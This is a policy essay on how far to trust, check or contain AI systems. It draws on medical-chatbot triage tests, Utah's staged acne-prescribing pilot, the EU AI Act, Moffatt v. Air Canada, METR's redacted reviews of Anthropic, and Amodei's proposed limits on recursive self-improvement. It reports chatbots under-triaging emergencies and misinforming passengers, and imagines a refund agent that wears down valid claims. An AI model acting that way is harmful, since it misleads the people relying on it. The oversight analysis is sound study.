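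The operators had put the chatbot's limits in its instructions, so enforcing them depended on the language model. Conventional software could do some of this more dependably, for example by displaying an emergency number beside every answer or sending certain requests to a fixed page or a person. Clinicians could review a random sample every day instead of waiting months. Operators would have to decide whether to keep the service anonymous, since anonymity makes people more willing to ask about embarrassing problems but prevents anyone from correcting bad advice.

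Deciding how urgently someone needs care is a particularly poor task to leave to a chatbot alone. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, and found that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. Clinicians wrote the cases as a stress test, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often the tool fails in ordinary use. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* later compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

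Medical AI can need less checking when its task is narrow. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Nolla Health system that can prescribe only from a short list of topical acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. This arrangement resembles a principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that agents should earn autonomy by showing they are reliable.

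By the rule of three, if there were no errors in 100 patients, we could be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. With 500 patients, that limit would fall to 0.6%. These guarantees are weak for medicine in general, and even the second wouldn't justify letting an AI system prescribe insulin, but they may be enough here because the list rules out the most dangerous prescriptions.

### The AI-written proof

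Accepting a formal proof requires almost no reliance on the AI that wrote it, because software can check it quickly. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the full proof in three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another took about 28 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of delegation "trustless". Experts still have to vet the formal statement, but here it is only two lines long, plus the definitions it uses.

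Some checkers couldn't process the proof. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the definitions. This is a good way for a checker to fail, since it delays the mathematicians but doesn't mislead them. Containment plays only a small part, mainly by protecting the checkers from malicious code.

The answers would change if Claude had written the proof only in English. Referees might have needed years to check it, and a mistake could have gone unnoticed for even longer. Mathematicians would then have had to decide how far to rely on Claude's record with other proofs, a problem much closer to the airline's.

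## What each conception asks of law and oversight

An airline can choose how much to rely on an AI system, check it and limit it, but its passengers have no say in that choice and may be harmed by a bad one. Lawmakers can intervene, and the rule they write depends on which idea they start from. A rule based on trust might require an AI refund agent to be fair, accurate and open about being a machine. A rule based on reliance would make the airline compensate passengers its agent misled. Lawmakers who start from verification would send an auditor, and those who start from containment would ban some uses.

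### Trustworthy AI in European law

The European Union has built its AI policy around trust. In 2019 its expert group published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which means being open about what a system does and explaining its decisions where possible. Zanotti and colleagues list the seven requirements that follow from these principles:

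- oversight by people, who stay free to make their own decisions
- technical robustness and safety
- protection of privacy and proper management of data
- transparency about the system and its decisions
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- concern for society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

Zanotti and colleagues keep the word "trustworthy" for AI, despite Metzinger's objection that only humans can be trustworthy, because accuracy is only one part of technical robustness and safety. They give the example of software that detects skin cancer. It has matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some versions do much worse on dark skin. A hospital also needs to know who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and how far doctors may base treatment on the software alone. Zanotti and colleagues think "reliable" is too narrow to cover these concerns.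 They propose treating trust in AI and trust in people as separate notions with a common core. Both require more than reliability, and both matter because the person trusting is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. For AI, the additional requirements include fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy.

A sceptic could reply that software that fails on dark skin is simply unreliable for those patients, and that measuring its accuracy for each group would show this. The point about responsibility is harder to reduce to reliability, but it doesn't show that "trustworthy" is a better word than, say, "responsible". The choice of word could matter in practice, because a passenger who hears that a refund agent is trustworthy may stop checking its answers, although an agent could meet all seven requirements and still be wrong about her fare.

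The guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act, published in July 2024, is law. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about certain others and does not regulate the rest. An airline's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act would mainly require that passengers know they are dealing with an AI system.

In mid-2026 EU lawmakers amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

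| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, including large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate |

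Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked for these standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Without the others, a developer knows that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust but has no official guide to how accurate is enough.

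Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time. The delay also hurts people the Act should protect, such as job applicants whom an AI system rejects, who have to wait 16 months longer for the high-risk rules than originally planned.

### Whether acceptable risk is the same as trustworthiness

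*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) makes the best-known objection to the Act's use of the word. It argues that the EU takes a simplistic view of trust by equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that it oversells what its regulation can achieve.

Suppose a government uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and regulators accept that it will wrongly accuse one honest claimant in 1,000. They have compared the total harm with the total benefit, and may have judged correctly. An honest claimant deciding whether to trust the system with her income has different concerns, such as whether anyone will listen if it accuses her. The system could pass the regulators' test without giving her any reason to trust it.

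The EU also has an economic aim. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), the EU expects that regulating the risks of AI will increase trust, and that people who trust AI will use it more. In an earlier version of their paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people's actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems they use. If so, people might avoid a good system that meets every rule and adopt a bad one that escapes the rules.

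Other writers are more sympathetic to the Act. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), which focuses on digital health, reads it as an attempt to create an "epistemic environment of trust". On one understanding of this phrase, the Act makes developers produce the evidence people need to judge a system for themselves, rather than certifying that the system deserves trust. This is a better aim than certification, though most patients will need a doctor or a regulator to interpret the evidence for them.

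*Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act's first article promotes "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. The paper treats this as a gap, but it may be a strength if O'Neill is right that more trust is a poor aim in itself. Lawmakers can then work on making systems deserve trust and let people's attitudes follow. This works only if the law sets a good standard for deserving trust, and Laux and colleagues doubt that it does.

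Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust as something that grows between communities and the people who build AI for them. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person, and reject the assumption that engineers can design trust and officials can certify it. A clinic's software might produce explanations that satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to patients. They also think people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination can reasonably distrust a system that follows every rule. A law based on their view might require developers to record whom they consulted and how the answers changed the design. This seems workable for a clinic that serves the same district for years, but it is less suited to an airline whose passengers may never fly with it again. Consultation also would not reveal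 that an AI agent had misread a fare rule.

### Social trust and the role of government

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that people confuse two kinds of trust, which he describes in *AI and Trust* (2025). Interpersonal trust is the trust people have in a friend because of who the friend is, and it depends on morals and reputation. Social trust lets people rely on strangers, and it depends mainly on laws and security technology. Someone who wants a package delivered across town can ask a friend or pay the post office, but only social trust can support a worldwide delivery service.

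Schneier describes social trust in terms of reliability and predictability, so most philosophers would probably call it reliance. He worries that people will treat AI systems as friends when the systems are services. Companies already profit from this mistake, and people will make it more easily with a chatbot that talks like a person. Schneier calls such services "double agents", because they appear to work for the user while also working for their owner. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it offers the best deal or because it paid a commission, and the user would find it hard to tell which.

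On this view the market won't solve the problem, because companies maximise profit and underinvest in security that protects other people. Governments therefore have to make companies safe to rely on, just as food safety laws let people eat in a restaurant without inspecting the kitchen. Schneier wants laws on transparency, safety, manipulation and minimum security, with penalties large enough to change companies' behaviour. He also wants universities, nonprofits or governments to build "public models" as a counterweight to corporate AI.

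The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an airline's refund agent asks so many follow-up questions that 500 passengers a month abandon valid claims worth $150 each. The airline gains $75,000 a month. If a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $750,000 for each month of the practice to deter a company that cares only about profit. If inspections raise the chance to one in two, a fine just above $150,000 a month is enough. Laws that make reliance safe therefore work better when someone also verifies compliance.

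Schneier criticises laws such as the AI Act for regulating AI systems instead of the people behind them. This seems only partly fair. Many of the Act's requirements describe systems, but the duties and fines fall on the companies that supply or use them. Schneier also concedes that governments already struggle to regulate corporations, which gives some reason to doubt they will do better with AI.

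### Compensation for people who relied on a system

Jake Moffatt, the passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about bereavement fares, took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

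Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant must show that the other party owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. None of these requirements depends on whether anyone can trust a chatbot. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It is sensible to give the airline the job of checking, because it can compare its chatbot's answers with its own rules before thousands of passengers see them, whereas each passenger would have to repeat the check.

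This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but later laws take a similar approach. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Claimants have also tried to hold software vendors liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in 2024 allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. If courts accept this theory, an airline and the company that sold it a refund agent might both be liable for the refund agent's decisions.

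The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proving one excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put this into national law. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a passenger in Moffatt's position. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

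Liability works best when mistakes come to light quickly and have an obvious victim. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars won't go to a tribunal, and many won't realise the answer was wrong. If one in 20 misled passengers claims, and each recovers only what they lost, the airline pays for 5% of the harm it causes. Passengers whose medical certificates leak may never find out which company leaked them. Someone has to check for failures like these before a victim complains.

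### Outside checks on AI developers

In September 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked whether AI companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety testing, or whether the law should require that testing before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

When outside testing depends on an agreement with the company, the company helps set the terms. METR (2026) describes such an arrangement for its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR was unpaid and had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

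Evaluators can still disagree with a company on these terms. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had drawn on a survey whose sample and questions could reveal little about the overall risk.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

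METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

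These reports are worth far more than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and was willing to contradict the company. But everyone else now has to rely on METR instead of Anthropic, much as people who read a company's audited accounts rely on the auditor because they don't see the invoices. The law defines an auditor's duties and can hold the auditor liable for careless work, whereas METR's access depended on an agreement with Anthropic.

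The Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, argued in a reply the same day that a reason for not publishing the material was not a reason for keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne seems to be right. Anthropic says it is worried that competitors will learn from the evidence, and a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk than publication. The committee would probably need technical advisers to understand the material.

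### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require more outside scrutiny. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law for the developers of the most advanced models with five elements:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
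3. Evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
5. Governments and companies must control the pace of the most advanced AI.

The details include giving the government power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators on site.

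Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the leading companies want regulation to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Amodei had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began the series, that Anthropic had long supported well-considered regulation even when this led people to accuse it of capture.

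Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

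A company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to examine a rule's effects than its proposer's motives. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, the largest companies would hardly notice and many start-ups would close. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. A limit on the pace of AI development would burden the leaders most if it applied only to them, but it would protect their lead if it also prevented rivals from catching up.

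A legal requirement to have evaluators would add little to what Anthropic does voluntarily if a company could choose its own evaluators and redact whatever evidence it liked. A stronger law would let a public body appoint the evaluators and see the unredacted evidence in confidence. The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to prefer this stronger law to having no law. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and put the responsibility for safety on developers. If governments left safety to developers, the public would depend even more on the companies that Sacks accuses of trying to manipulate the rules.

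### Legal limits on what a system may do

A ban doesn't require anyone to measure a system's accuracy or judge whether it deserves trust. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in most workplaces, for example, so an employer can't justify using it by showing that it is right 99% of the time. The 2026 amendments extend this approach by expanding the restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project.

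A legal ban is weaker than containment in the engineering sense. A cap in an airline's payment software blocks payments over the limit whether or not anybody intends to obey it, while a ban works only if people fear the penalty or the authorities catch them. A ban will also affect a company that sells a deepfake app more than somebody who runs a downloaded model at home. Lawmakers can get closer to containment by requiring companies to build in a technical limit, or by controlling something the system needs. For example, a medical AI system can't do much harm with prescription drugs if pharmacies won't accept its prescriptions.

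Amodei's speed limits are meant to contain a process rather than a single system, and they would be hard to enforce without better measurement. Suppose a law allowed a company's models to improve at up to twice their earlier rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would be too wide to show whether Anthropic was complying. A compulsory wait is easier to check, because an inspector only has to compare two dates, but somebody still has to decide which models are strong enough to trigger it.

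### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments. The pilot combines containment, verification and reliance. The containment is a short list of topical treatments that the system may prescribe. If conventional software enforces the list, the system can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects, however badly it misreads a case.

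The amount of checking then falls in stages:

| Patients | What a physician does | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Stops errors and builds a record |
| 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Builds a record and can correct errors, but not before treatment starts |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Looks for changes while mostly relying on the record |

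Moving to later review is reasonable partly because a patient can usually stop using a cream without lasting harm. It would be harder to defend for a treatment whose first dose could be dangerous.

The second stage provides most of the evidence, since completing it without an error would lower the rule-of-three bound from about 3% to about 0.6%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of treating the first 100 patients without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰), but less than a 1% chance of treating all 500 without one. Even an error rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. A single error among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.95%, so regulators who use a schedule like this should decide in advance how many errors, and of what kind, would keep the system from advancing to the next stage.

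The weekly samples are instead meant to show whether the system is getting worse. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%. The first week's sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one error, and three weeks of samples would have a 95% chance. Many patients could receive a wrong prescription in the meantime. Regulators could reduce this risk by sending the system back to the first stage after any major update, which would require another 100 approvals.

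All these figures assume that the physician recognises the system's errors. If the physician sees only the information the system used, both could mistake a rash for acne, and the case would count as a success. The patient would probably know within a few months that the cream wasn't working, so a regulator could learn more by also requiring the company to ask patients whether the treatment worked.
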